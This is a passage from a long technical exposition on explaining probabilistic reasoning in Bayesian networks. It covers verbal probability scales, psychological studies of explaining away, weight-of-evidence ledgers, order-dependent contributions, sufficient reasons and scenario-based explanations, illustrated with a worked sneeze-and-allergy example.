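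Signs also don't show how large an effect is. Suppose paw marks were found in 90% of houses without pets, perhaps because visitors often bring pets. Every sign in the trace would stay the same, but the probability of a cold would only go from 52% to 51% and back to 52%. A user who saw only the signs would think the barking was as important as before.

With three or more possibilities, the sizes of the changes in support can even determine whether belief in one of them rises or falls. *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (Sember and Zukerman, 1989) works through a case with three rival hypotheses, which we can think of as three suspects. New evidence raises the causal support for suspect 1 from 0.30 to 0.33, yet the belief in suspect 1's guilt falls from 45% to 43%, because the support for suspect 2 rises by a larger proportion, from 0.38 to 0.46. Only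 suspect 3 loses support, and suspect 1 gains almost nothing from that because other evidence had already all but ruled suspect 3 out.

Sember and Zukerman's method tries to predict this kind of surprise. They assume that a reader who sees support for a hypothesis rise expects belief in it to rise too. If it does, a one-line explanation is enough. If it doesn't, the method looks for the competing hypothesis responsible. Here it would explain that, with suspect 3 ruled out, suspects 1 and 2 compete directly and suspect 2 gained more. They say that users with varied backgrounds seemed satisfied with such explanations, but report no experiment.

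### "Unlikely" and "very unlikely"

Words can convey how large a probability is without figures. QIQ describes events with adjectives and the strengths of causes with adverbs of frequency, so a cold is "very unlikely" and a cat "commonly" causes an allergy. By default it prints the number beside the phrase.

Henrion and Druzdzel draw on earlier studies of how people understand such phrases. People agree fairly well on their order, and hardly anyone would rank "unlikely" above "likely". They differ considerably about which numbers the phrases stand for, and nuclear safety engineers mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do. The same person may also use a phrase differently depending on the context, meaning one probability by "unlikely" for an allergic reaction to an antibiotic and another for death during an operation. People seem to know that others use the words differently,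 because they assign a wider range of numbers to a phrase when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves.

QIQ therefore offers several scales for turning numbers into words. Users can choose among them, supply their own, or use a different scale for each event. This may help a single user who takes the time to choose a scale, but two people could still infer different probabilities from the same printed report.

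A scale can also give nearly equal probabilities different labels when they fall on either side of a boundary. In QIQ's output, a cold at 0.08 is "very unlikely" and a cat at 0.10 is "unlikely". After the sneeze, the cold is "slightly more likely than not" at 52%, and after the barking it is "fairly unlikely" at 44%. Hardly anyone who read "fairly unlikely" would guess 44%. Nyberg and colleagues' explanations have the same problem, since a rise of 28 points counts as "moderate" and one of 32 as "great". But the researchers showed their participants the scale, which at least fixes what the words mean.

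Henrion and Druzdzel cite a study by Elsaesser and Henrion in which the difference between two probabilities predicted people's choice of phrases such as "slightly less likely" better than their ratio did. QIQ also chooses its phrases by the difference. But this would make a rise in the risk of dying from 0.1% to 1% sound trivial, because the difference is less than one percentage point, even though the risk has increased tenfold. For rare and serious events, a program would do better to print the numbers.

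### How people handle Harry's problem

Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud as they worked on Harry's problem. Most found it easy to answer in words and got the direction of every change right. They judged a cold about as likely as not after the sneeze, less likely after the paw marks, and more likely again after the barking. They used almost no numbers. Some traced the evidence from one event to the next, much as in the sign trace, but more of them compared a few complete stories about what had happened.

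This suggests that explaining away comes naturally. However, Henrion and Druzdzel don't report how many people took part. The wording of the problem also makes the inference easier, because it presents the cold and the allergy as the two possible causes of the sneeze and then asks how each discovery should change Harry's belief.

Controlled experiments have been much less encouraging. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tested 51 students under favorable conditions. The students saw a diagram in which two bodily processes each caused a third, then 32 cases showing whether each process was high or low. Each cause was high half the time and, when high, had a 50% chance of producing the effect. The students then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one cause, and earned 8 cents for each correct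 answer.

| What the students knew | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The effect was high | 71% | 59% |
| The effect and the other cause were high | 60% | 70% |
| The effect was high and the other cause low | 100% | 69% |

Learning that the other cause was high should have lowered the estimate by 11 points, but instead raised it by 11. The last row is perhaps more surprising, because it requires no weighing of probabilities. None of the 32 cases had a high effect with both causes low, so if the effect was high and one cause was low, the other had to be high.

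People do somewhat better when the variables are quantities. In Rottman and Hastie's second experiment, 50 students saw the same kind of structure with values from 0 to 100. For a given level of the effect, each extra point on one cause should have lowered the estimate of the other by 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction was 0.14 to 0.42 points, and only five students reduced their estimates by more than the correct amount.

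Other studies give similar results. In *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, Derringer and Rottman (2018) had 230 people learn about the features of invented microbes from examples, without telling them how the features were related. In one set of examples, the correct probability of a feature was 82% when the rival cause was absent and 47% when it was present. The average answers were 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points instead of 35. They also report gaps of about 15 and 25 points in a study by Rehder and Waldmann (2017), where the correct gap was 46.

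Rehder and Waldmann compared people who read a description of the causes with people who saw data from which they could work out the relationships. Those who read the description made larger errors. This is a concern for anyone who designs explanations, because a program that displays its arrows and describes them in words gives users much the same kind of information as that description.

### Why people explain away too little

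Sometimes the correct change in probability is small. Cruz and colleagues told 37 people about an island where three kinds of mosquito spread a fever, and asked only whether a probability went up, went down or stayed the same. For someone with the fever, learning of a bite from one kind of mosquito should lower the probability of a bite from another by about 4 percentage points. Participants chose "lower" about 35% of the time, no better than guessing among the three answers. Learning that the person had *not* been bitten by the first kind should raise the probability by about 16 points, and about two thirds of the answers were right.

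How much one cause explains away another depends on how common the causes are. The mosquito bites each had a probability of 70%, whereas colds and allergies are rare in Harry's network. If half of all visitors had a cold and half had an allergy, confirming Harry's allergy would lower the probability of a cold only from 68% to 52%, instead of from 52% to 9% as in his network. Rottman and Hastie suggest that people might explain away properly when causes are very rare or very strong, but they did not test this. Harry's causes are both, which could explain why the people who thought aloud succeeded. But small changes in probability cannot fully explain why Rottman and Hastie's students failed, because the students also missed a gap of 40 points.

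Rehder also explains this error with his mutation sampler, a model in which people imagine only a few states and start from a prototype. Someone thinking about Harry might start by picturing him with a cold, an allergy and a sneeze. Only about 5% of sneezing visitors have both conditions. Anyone who gives that case too much weight will think a cold fairly likely even after the allergy is confirmed.

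His 2025 experiment, with 112 students, tested the model on a related error. It used a network in which one variable causes two others, which both cause a fourth. If the state of the first variable is known and nothing is known about the fourth, the two in the middle are independent. When every cause made its effect more likely, students' estimates for one middle variable still rose by an average of 9.6 points if the other was present. When one of the four arrows stood for a cause that prevented its effect, no combination of states fitted all four arrows, so the model predicted that people would have no favourite starting point. The average error fell to 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result supports Rehder's account of where people start, but the experiment did not test explaining away itself.

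### Treating evidence as a fixed pie

People can also overestimate how much two causes compete. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* (Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado, 2019) shows that people tend to dismiss evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well, as if it could not support one without counting against the other. Someone reasoning this way would say that Harry's sneeze is no evidence of a cold, because an allergy would cause it just as often. In fact the sneeze raises the probability of each from 8% to 52%. Both can rise because the probability that he has neither, which was 85% before he sneezed, falls. Dismissing the evidence would be correct only if exactly one of the two explanations had to be true.

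In the first of the experiments described in *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, from the Association for Psychological Science, 49 people considered cases such as that of Ann, who had tested positive for explosives. The test had a 94% chance of being positive if she had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled playing cards, as she claimed. Participants recognised in only 40% of trials that a positive result supported both claims, and in about as many they answered that they could not tell. With a negative result, which counts against both claims, they were right more than 80% of the time.

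The error was hard to correct. In a second experiment with 193 people, a reminder that neither explanation might be true helped only slightly. Those who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, so they apparently thought the evidence was irrelevant rather than just being unsure how to read it. In a third experiment, with 201 people, stating the rate of false positives made no meaningful difference. *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision* later failed to replicate the first experiment, but it had only 16 participants, so it is weak evidence either way. Lagnado (2021), in *Competing Causes*, reports that legal experts make the mistake too, although he considers lay people fairly good at reasoning about causes qualitatively.

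The two errors may be connected. A person who thinks the sneeze is no evidence for a cold never raises the probability of a cold, and so has no increase to reverse on learning of the allergy. This explanation partly fits Rottman and Hastie's students. Observing the effect should have raised their estimates from 50% to 71%, but they reached only 59%. The explanation does not account for the further rise to 70% when they learned of the other cause.

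### When the correct step looks wrong

These results weaken Pearl's claim that people find local steps easy to interpret. Each line of the trace from the barking to the cold is easy to read, but for a step to be meaningful, a person must also be able to judge whether it is plausible, and people's judgments here are unreliable. If Rottman and Hastie's students had checked a program's work, many would probably have objected to the correct fall from 71% to 60% and accepted a rise. A user's surprise is therefore weak evidence that the program has made a mistake.

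The step can still make sense to people who would not have thought of it themselves. Nyberg and colleagues found that explanations improved people's answers to questions about two causes with a common effect. If a program used only steps that its users would have taken unaided, it would have to leave out explaining away or copy their errors.

But the explanation has to include what people tend to miss. If a program reports only that a confirmed allergy lowers the probability of a cold from 52% to 9%, a reader might suppose that allergies protect against colds. If it adds that the probability was 8% before the sneeze, the reader can see that the allergy has only removed the reason for suspecting a cold. To prevent the opposite error, the program could report that the sneeze ruled out Harry having neither condition, which had been 85% likely. This shows how both conditions could become more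 likely at once. Sember and Zukerman's idea of giving longer explanations when the answer will surprise the reader would also help, provided the program always expected explaining away to surprise readers.

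## Tracing a belief to its evidence

The four steps from the barking to the cold explain a single change in belief. Someone who sees only the final 45% will want to know which evidence it depends on and how much each item contributes. A physician who learns that a film came from the wrong patient needs to know which conclusions to reconsider, and one deciding whether to repeat the film needs to know how much it contributes.

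### Justifications that a program can withdraw

Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 dealt only with dependence. With each statement a program believed, it stored a justification, which listed the statements that supported it. Like Doyle's later rules, a justification could also list statements that the program must *not* believe. A program without probabilities might reason about Harry like this:

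| Statement | Justification |
|---|---|
| 1. There are paw marks. | observed |
| 2. There is a cat. | statement 1, unless there is a dog |
| 3. Harry has an allergy. | statement 2 |
| 4. Harry has no cold. | statement 3, since an allergy accounts for the sneeze |

When Harry hears barking, the program adds the statement that there is a dog. Statement 2 loses its justification, so the program withdraws it, then withdraws statements 3 and 4, but keeps statement 1. If Harry had also heard a miaow, statement 2 would have had another justification and the program would have kept it. To explain a belief, the program follows the justifications back to observations and assumptions. When two beliefs contradict each other, it can do the same to find an assumption it could give up.

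This kind of dependence is all or nothing. The barking makes the program drop its belief in the cat altogether, whereas in the sneeze network it only lowers the probability of a cat from 82% to 62%. When the program has to give up one of several assumptions, the justifications don't show which is weakest. Endorsements added to such records what kind of support a belief had, but not how strong that support was.

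In a Bayesian network, the graph shows which findings could affect a belief. New evidence can change which of them do, even though the network stays the same. For example, the barking is irrelevant to Harry's cold until he finds paw marks.

### Pearl's record of support

Each node in Pearl's scheme stores the support from each neighbour separately. The calculation requires this, but Pearl also calls it a "breakdown record of the sources of belief". He suggests that people use a similar record to retrace their assumptions, revise a model and produce arguments. He gives no evidence about people, but a program can clearly benefit from the record. In the murder trial, the killer's node held separate lists for the testimony, the fingerprints and the alibi. If the alibi witness admits to lying, the program replaces that list with (1, 1, 1), and the probability that suspect 1 is the killer rises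 from 34% back to 84%. A lawyer could also build an argument from the lists, since only the alibi contradicts the testimony and fingerprints that implicate suspect 1.

However, the record groups support by neighbour rather than by finding. In the sneeze network, the cold's only neighbour is sneezing, so its node holds just the starting odds and one message, which doesn't list the paw marks or the barking. To find them, a reader has to follow the messages back through the allergy, the cat and the paw marks to the dog. The trail is complete, but it doesn't show how much of the 45% is due to the barking.

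### The weight of evidence

For a single finding, the likelihood ratio measures the contribution. With two findings E₁ and E₂, Bayes' rule gives

odds(H | E₁, E₂) = odds(H) × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not H, E₁)]

If the findings are independent of each other given H, and also given not H, then E₁ drops out of the last bracket. Each finding now has a likelihood ratio of its own, whatever else is known. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

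log odds after = log odds before + W(E₁) + W(E₂), where W(E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Horvitz and Heckerman's mid-1980s paper *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* traces this quantity to the philosopher Charles Peirce. In 1878 he called it the "weight of evidence", because such quantities add up like weights on a scale. Alan Turing and others later rediscovered it.

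With logarithms to base 2, a weight of 1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. For a smoker with an abnormal film at the chest clinic, the weights for cancer are:

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds for any patient (0.048) | | −4.37 |
| Patient smokes | 2.3 | +1.20 |
| Film is abnormal | 9 | +3.17 |
| Total | | 0.00 |

A total of zero means even odds, or 50%. The film counts for more than twice as much as the smoking. If the film turns out to belong to someone else, the physician can cross out its line and add up the rest.

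In 1984, David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones used balance sheets of this kind in a system for diagnosing dyspepsia in Glasgow. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz call them "evidence ledger sheets" in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991) and consider their explanations easy to follow. The sheets add the weights for a hypothesis and subtract the weights against it.

The sheet gives the wrong probability if the findings depend on each other. At the clinic, bronchitis on its own has a weight of 0.44 for cancer, but its weight is zero once the physician knows that the patient smokes. Adding 0.44 to the sheet above would give a probability of 58% instead of 50%.

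The numbers also have to measure the strength of the evidence. Horvitz and Heckerman call a measure of change "modular" if it doesn't depend on earlier evidence, and they show that MYCIN's certainty factors were not modular. MYCIN stored one fixed factor with each rule, but the original definition makes a supporting finding's factor the share of the remaining doubt that it removes, which can vary with the order of the findings. Suppose a disease has a probability of 1%, and two independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 99. The first to arrive raises the probability from 1% to 50% and gets a certainty factor of 0.49. The second raises it from 50% to 99% and gets 0.98, although the two findings are equally strong.

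INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, had a related fault. Experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a doctor should suspect a disease in a patient with a given finding, and the program added up these ratings. Each rating already reflects how common the disease is, so adding several ratings counts the disease's frequency more than once.

With more than two hypotheses, adding even good weights may not give the exact probability. Pearl points out that findings which are independent given each hypothesis are usually not independent given its negation. In the murder trial, the two laboratory reports are independent if we know who held the weapon last, but not if we know only that it was someone other than suspect 1, because one report then helps to show whether it was suspect 2 or suspect 3. Adding the two weights gives a probability of 51.1% for suspect 1 instead of the correct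 51.6%, and the error can be larger in other cases. PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, could avoid this error by comparing two diseases at a time. According to Lacave and Díez, it drew a bar for each possible observation, whose length showed the weight for one disease against the other.

### Six orders for three findings

A cat could account for both the sneeze and the paw marks, so Harry's findings are not independent given the cold. How much each finding contributes depends on what he already knows. The figures below show the change in the probability of a cold, in percentage points, for each possible order of the three findings. The changes in each row add up to the rise from 8% to 45%, apart from rounding.

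| Order | Sneeze | Paw marks | Barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneeze, paw marks, barking | +44 | −26 | +18 |
| Sneeze, barking, paw marks | +44 | −7 | 0 |
| Barking, sneeze, paw marks | +44 | −7 | 0 |
| Paw marks, sneeze, barking | +19 | 0 | +18 |
| Paw marks, barking, sneeze | +37 | 0 | 0 |
| Barking, paw marks, sneeze | +37 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +37.5 | −6.7 | +6.0 |

The paw marks take away 26 points, 7 or none, and the barking adds 18 or none, depending on the order in which we add the evidence. All of these figures are correct, so we can say how much the barking contributed only if we specify which evidence was already included.

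Using weights instead of probabilities doesn't remove the dependence on order. After the sneeze, the weight of the paw marks is −1.59 without the barking and −0.43 with it. Lacave and Díez note the same problem in a graphical balance sheet that Madigan and colleagues designed for Bayesian networks in 1996, where the importance of a finding depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence. Two physicians who entered the same findings in different orders would get the same diagnosis with different explanations.

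One remedy is to average the contributions over all the orders, as in the last row. This average is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to share a group's winnings among its members. It doesn't depend on the order, and the averaged contributions add up to the total change. But the −6.7 for the paw marks is the average of one fall of 26 points, two of 7 and three cases of no change, so a reader cannot check it by imagining any one situation.

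The average also depends on what counts as evidence. If Harry takes the sneeze for granted and asks only about his later discoveries, there are two orders left to average over. The paw marks then get −16.5 points and the barking +9. The contribution of the paw marks has more than doubled, although nothing about the house or his health has changed.

A program could instead report the interactions. For Harry, the sneeze adds 44 points on its own, the paw marks subtract 26 in combination with the sneeze, and the barking adds 18 in combination with both. Every other combination contributes nothing. This is probably the most informative numerical summary because it comes close to describing what happened, since the barking matters only as a correction to the paw marks. But ten findings have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a program would need a rule for choosing which to show.

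### Leaving findings out

A simpler method is to remove one finding at a time from the full set and see what changes. Without the sneeze, the probability of a cold would be 8%, so the sneeze contributes 37 points. By the same test, the paw marks contribute −7 and the barking +18. These figures don't depend on the order of the findings, and Harry can use them to work out what to believe if he misheard the barking. But they add up to about 47 points, while the total change was 37.

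The method can also miss evidence. Suppose Harry both hears the dog and sees it. Removing either observation alone changes nothing, because the other still proves there is a dog. The method therefore assigns each a contribution of zero, although together they add 18 points.

INSITE, a program that Henri Suermondt developed in the early 1990s, handles this by removing sets of findings as well as single ones. As Lacave and Díez describe it, INSITE measures the cost of an omission with a quantity called cross-entropy, which compares the probabilities of a variable's values d with and without the omitted findings:

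cost = sum over d of P(d | all evidence) × log [P(d | all evidence) / P(d | remaining evidence)]

The cost of omission is zero if leaving out a finding makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For Harry's cold, with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.71 for the sneeze, 0.11 for the barking, 0.02 for the paw marks, and only 0.02 for the barking and paw marks together. A shorter explanation can therefore safely leave out both the barking and the paw marks, but should not leave out the barking alone. Testing each finding separately would not show that both can be safely omitted.

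This measure of a finding's influence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the finding raised or lowered the probability. To determine that, INSITE traces the chains of nodes that connect the findings to the conclusion and checks whether each chain agrees or conflicts with the overall result. On the graph, it highlights the chains that agree and shades those that conflict. In Harry's case, the probability rises overall from 8% to 45%, and the chain from the paw marks conflicts with that rise.

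INSITE needs only the results of inference, so it works with any inference algorithm, including join trees and message passing. But its computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows. In *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, Suermondt and Cooper tested the program in anaesthesia and found that people who saw its explanations diagnosed more accurately than people who used the same network without them.

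BANTER, a later medical program based on INSITE, reports the most influential findings and the strongest and shortest paths from them to the diagnosis. It defines the strength of a path as the smallest change in probability at any node along it. With all of Harry's evidence entered, the paths from the sneeze, the paw marks and the barking all have a strength of 37 points, because they all end at the cold, whose probability changes less than that of any other node on them. A user could tell only from the lengths of the paths that the sneeze matters most.

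### The smallest set that settles a decision

People often want an explanation of a decision rather than of a probability. A sufficient reason is a set of findings that guarantees the decision whatever the other findings are, but would no longer do so if any finding were removed from the set.

Suppose Harry takes cold medicine if the probability of a cold is at least 40%. "No barking" here means that he listened and heard none:

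| Findings | Probability of a cold |
|---|---|
| No sneeze | below 1% |
| Sneeze, no paw marks, with or without barking | 67% |
| Sneeze, paw marks, no barking | 25% |
| Sneeze, paw marks, barking | 45% |

Harry is in the last row, so he takes the medicine. The sneeze and the barking are a sufficient reason, because together they guarantee a probability of at least 45%, whether or not the marks on the furniture came from paws.

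If his threshold were 50%, he would not take the medicine, and the sufficient reason would be the paw marks alone, because the probability never exceeds 45% when they are present. The two explanations have no finding in common, even though the evidence and the probability are the same in both cases. Neither shows what raised the probability from 8% to 45%. A sufficient reason is useful for deciding which observations to double-check before acting, but it does not explain how the evidence changed a belief.

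A program can find such reasons by describing the network's decisions, which are based on probabilities, with a logical formula. For Harry's 40% threshold, the formula is "sneeze, and either no paw marks or barking". *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents a method for compiling a network into such formulas. It fills in the findings group by group and checks whether those still missing could change the decision. If they can't, it skips all their combinations. Earlier methods for general networks handled only decisions between two options, while this one allows more and compiles considerably faster. The form of the formulas lets a program quickly derive both sufficient reasons and "necessary reasons", which identify the smallest changes to the findings that could overturn a decision. At Harry's 40% threshold, removing either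 the sneeze or the barking would overturn it.

Zhang and Darwiche illustrate this with three features, D, E and F. A case belongs to the class if it meets two conditions. It must have D or lack E, and it must also lack D, lack E or have F. For one such case, they derive two sufficient reasons, the absence of E and the presence of both D and F. They print the case as lacking F. But then the presence of F could not be a reason, and adding E alone would overturn the decision, which they say is impossible. Their reasons are correct for a case that has F. The guarantee covers what the program computes, but people can still make mistakes when they write down or read the result.

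Koriche and Bounia (2026) write in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that sufficient reasons are also often too large to be practical, because people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Researchers have therefore turned to smaller sets of findings that make a decision likely instead of certain. A set's score is the probability that a random case with the same values for those findings would get the same decision. At the 40% threshold, the sneeze alone scores 66%, and the sneeze and barking together score 100%.

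But finding the best small set of features to explain a particular decision is computationally hard, even when the classifier is a decision tree. Koriche and Bounia offer an efficient method for a different problem, finding the few features that best determine a classifier's decisions across all cases. This would help a hospital judge a program as a whole, but would not necessarily help a patient whose case is unusual.

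### Where the numbers come from

All these methods trace a belief back to findings, but the belief also depends on the numbers in the network. Henrion and Druzdzel assume that a dog leaves paw marks with probability 0.5. The final probability of a cold would be 30% if that figure were 0.1 and 51% if it were 0.9. This 21-point difference is more than the barking ever contributes, but a balance sheet of Harry's findings would not include it.

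Henrion and colleagues write a probability of this kind as P(X | s), where s stands for the assessor's background knowledge. The notation doesn't show whether s consists of ten thousand patient records or a guess.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an unusually full account of where the numbers in CHILD, their network for diagnosing blue babies, came from. An expert supplied 230 numbers, specifying 114 probability distributions. The team then ran textbook cases through the network and altered 13 of the distributions to get reasonable results. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but if someone changed a number to make a typical case come out right, it is partly circular to cite that number as a reason for the diagnosis in a typical case.

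In large networks, experts may never have considered most of the numbers individually. PATHFINDER required over 75,000 subjective probabilities. To save work, its builders asked the expert which large groups of probabilities were equal, then asked for one value per group. The designers of MUNIN, the network for muscle recordings, assumed an underlying mathematical model. QMR, a network for internal medicine in which a symptom could have up to 80 possible diseases as parents, used the noisy-OR. A physician who traces a diagnosis back to one of these entries may find a modelling assumption rather than a judgment about the disease.

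CHILD's expert also gave a range for each probability to show how uncertain the estimate was. Spiegelhalter and colleagues converted each estimate and its range into a number of imaginary past cases, to which the program could add real ones. Suppose an expert says that 90% of cancer patients have an abnormal film. If the team treats this opinion as worth 10 cases, and only 5 of the next 10 cancer patients have abnormal films, the estimate falls to 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the team treats it as worth 1,000 cases, the estimate stays at about 90%. A larger total means that new cases will change the estimate less, but once the program has combined the real and imaginary cases, nobody can tell from the total how many were real. Storing the two counts separately would take very little memory and would let a physician see whether an estimate was based mostly on opinion or on data.

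Tracing a result that looks wrong to its inputs can also change the expert's mind. Henrion and colleagues describe a model for treating diseased apple trees, which concluded in one case that spraying with fungicide was barely worthwhile. The expert disagreed. He and the analyst then reviewed the more strongly held opinions from which the model had derived this result, and he decided that the model was right. For comparison, the researchers also built a rule-based system for the same problem. They had tuned its rules to match the expert's judgments as closely as possible, so it was unlikely to produce a result that he would disagree with and learn from.

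## Explanation by stories and by arguments

Measures of influence show how much Harry's findings matter, but they don't describe what might have happened in the house. Most people who thought aloud about his problem compared a few complete stories. Henrion and Druzdzel therefore designed their program QIQ so that it could explain a probability by listing and comparing the most likely scenarios.

### Four stories about Harry

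Once Harry has sneezed, seen the paw marks and heard the barking, there is certainly a dog, and only four scenarios remain possible:

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| A cat set off an allergy, which made him sneeze. He has no cold. | 55.2% |
| A cold made him sneeze. There is no cat. | 38.3% |
| He has a cold, and a cat has also set off his allergy. | 5.3% |
| He has a cold, and there is a cat, but he has no allergy. | 1.2% |

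Each figure comes from multiplying entries in the local tables. For the cold without a cat, the entries are 0.08 for the cold, 0.9 for no cat, 0.9 for sneezing, 0.1 for the dog, 0.5 for the barking and 0.55 for the paw marks. Their product is 0.00178. The four products add up to 0.00465, so the cold without a cat gets 0.00178 / 0.00465, or 38.3%.

The probabilities of the three stories with a cold add up to the exact answer, 45%. Someone who compares only the two most likely stories gets 38.3 / (55.2 + 38.3), or 41%. That is close because the two stories cover over 93% of the probability. The error cannot exceed the total probability of the omitted stories, which is 6.5 percentage points here. QIQ groups minor stories on one line and prints their total, so a user can see how much the explanation leaves out.

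QIQ also prints reasons why one story is more likely than another. It explains that the cold story is less likely than the cat story because colds are rare (0.08, against 0.92 for no cold), although cats are rare too (0.1 against 0.9). But it gave the same reasons after the sneeze alone, when the two stories were almost equally likely (47% and 48%). The paw marks widened the gap because they are more likely in a house with a cat and a dog (0.775) than in one with only a dog (0.55). QIQ is supposed to report any contrast larger than a factor of 1.2, but the printed explanation omits this one, which is 1.4, so a reader learns why both stories are plausible but not how the evidence changed their relative probability.

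### The story nobody considered

Henrion and Druzdzel warn that ignoring a likely scenario can cause severe bias. In an invented example, money disappears from a locked office. The investigators think that either the cleaner took it or the manager miscounted. They correctly judge theft by the cleaner to be one and a half times as likely as a miscount, and conclude that the cleaner is guilty with probability 60%. But a former assistant kept a key, and theft by the assistant is as likely as the other two stories together. The probabilities of the three stories are therefore in the ratio 3 : 2 : 5, and the probability that the cleaner took the money is only 30%.

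The investigators compared their two stories correctly but wrongly assumed that these covered every possibility. Checking the comparison again would not reveal that mistake. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* that comparing several scenarios is supposed to prevent tunnel vision in law. However, the comparison shows only how probable each scenario is relative to the others considered. QIQ can search every combination of values in Harry's network, but it cannot find a story that needs a variable the network lacks, such as the double in the eyewitness case.

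### Committing to one story

In *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, Pearl went further and proposed that a program should sometimes accept the single most probable scenario outright, which he calls the most probable explanation. His argument starts from everyday behaviour. John wants cereal, reaches for the cupboard without hesitation, finds it empty and concludes that Mary must have finished the box at breakfast. John replaces one firm belief with another, apparently without passing through degrees of doubt.

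Pearl thinks this is often sensible. If John is wrong, he has wasted a few steps. Firm beliefs are also easier than probabilities to store, communicate and match to ready-made rules for action. Choosing a whole scenario also keeps the beliefs consistent, unlike accepting every sufficiently probable statement. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who accepts anything more than 99% probable must believe that each ticket will lose.

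The calculation needs only a small change to Pearl's message passing. Where a node used to add up the probabilities of all the ways the other variables could turn out, it now keeps the largest. For each value x of a variable, the result is

BEL*(x) = the largest value of P(x, all other variables | evidence)

and the variable takes the value for which this is greatest.

A small change in the numbers can therefore replace the whole story. In Pearl's medical example, a patient has two of four possible symptoms. Either disease 1 caused both, or diseases 2 and 3 caused one each. With a starting probability of 1% for disease 1, the second story is almost nine times as probable as the first. If that probability rises past about 8%, the program switches from diseases 2 and 3 to disease 1. Pearl compares this to the way people abruptly change their minds over a minor clue.

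The explanation he suggests for this patient begins by saying that "we have ruled out" disease 1, so the patient must have diseases 2 and 3. But the program had only assumed that disease 1 was absent, in order to work out one of the two cases it was comparing. With Pearl's figures, the probability of disease 1 is still 16%, which a physician would want to know.

Pearl limits his proposal to cases where the best explanation is much more probable than the next, or where someone must choose and all mistakes are equally bad, as in a multiple-choice exam. He also recommends reporting the probability of the best explanation, that of the runner-up, and how likely further tests are to change them. This is good advice, but it brings back much of the uncertainty that committing to one story was meant to remove.

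### A probable story with an improbable part

The most probable story can include something that is probably false. Pearl shows this with his faulty circuit, in which input 1, input 3 or both must have failed. This time, suppose input 1 fails with probability 0.45 and input 3 with probability 0.4. The possible stories are:

| What failed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Input 1 only | 40.3% |
| Input 3 only | 32.8% |
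| Both | 26.9% |

In the most probable story, input 3 is working, but the probability that it has failed is 32.8% + 26.9%, or about 60%. An engineer who accepts that story will therefore believe that input 3 works when it has probably failed. Choosing the likeliest state of each input separately gives the story in which both failed, which is the least probable of the three. An engineer who has to name the complete fault needs the most probable story, but deciding whether to test input 3 requires the probability that it has failed.

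### How much a story should include

The best story can also change when we ask for more detail, even without new evidence. After Harry's sneeze alone, the cat story is narrowly ahead of the cold story, at 47.7% to 46.7%. But a story might also have to specify whether there are paw marks on the furniture, although Harry has not looked. If there is a cat, the probability of paw marks is 57%, so the cat story splits into two versions with similar probabilities. If there is no cat, the probability of no paw marks is 86%, so one version keeps most of the cold story's probability. The best story is then a cold, no cat and no paw marks, at 40%, compared with 27% for a cat, an allergy and paw marks.

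Pearl describes a similar case, in which a medical test leaves someone with an 80% chance of being healthy. The person imagines ten equally likely ways of enjoying that health, such as a trip to the Bahamas. Each healthy scenario then has a probability of 8%, so the "best" explanation of the test result is the disease, at 20%. Pearl proposes including only possible causes of the evidence, and distinguishing between them only where the difference matters for a decision. That would exclude both the holidays and the unseen paw marks, but someone has to decide what matters before the program runs.

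Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, try to automate that choice. They allow explanations that leave out variables, and they score each explanation as a whole by its likelihood ratio.

One of their examples, taken from earlier work by Shimony, concerns a Mr Smith who has survived his holiday. He is healthy with probability 0.8, and healthy people usually go hiking while ill people usually stay at home. If the model treats hiking as one option, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If it lists 100 equally likely trails, each hiking story becomes so improbable that the most probable explanation is that he was ill and stayed at home. Yet in both models, the probability that he was healthy, given that he survived, is 84%. By likelihood ratio, the best explanation is simply that he was healthy, however many trails there are.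 He would survive with probability 0.99 if healthy and 0.74 if ill, a ratio of 1.34, and adding any detail to the explanation lowers that ratio.

Apart from the dog, which is certain, the allergy scores highest in Harry's case, at 17.6 against 9.3 for the cold. "A cat gave him an allergy" is a good short account of the evidence, but a reader who saw only that would not know that the probability of a cold is still 45%.

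### Stories in court

Criminal trials already involve competing stories, so they suit explanation by stories. *Extracting Scenarios from a Bayesian Network as Explanations for Legal Evidence* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues) justifies the approach on the grounds that jurors need context to make sense of a network's conclusions. In the fuller method of *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, 2016), the modeller builds each story into the network from a template. A murder template, for example, has places for a motive, an opportunity, the killing and the death.

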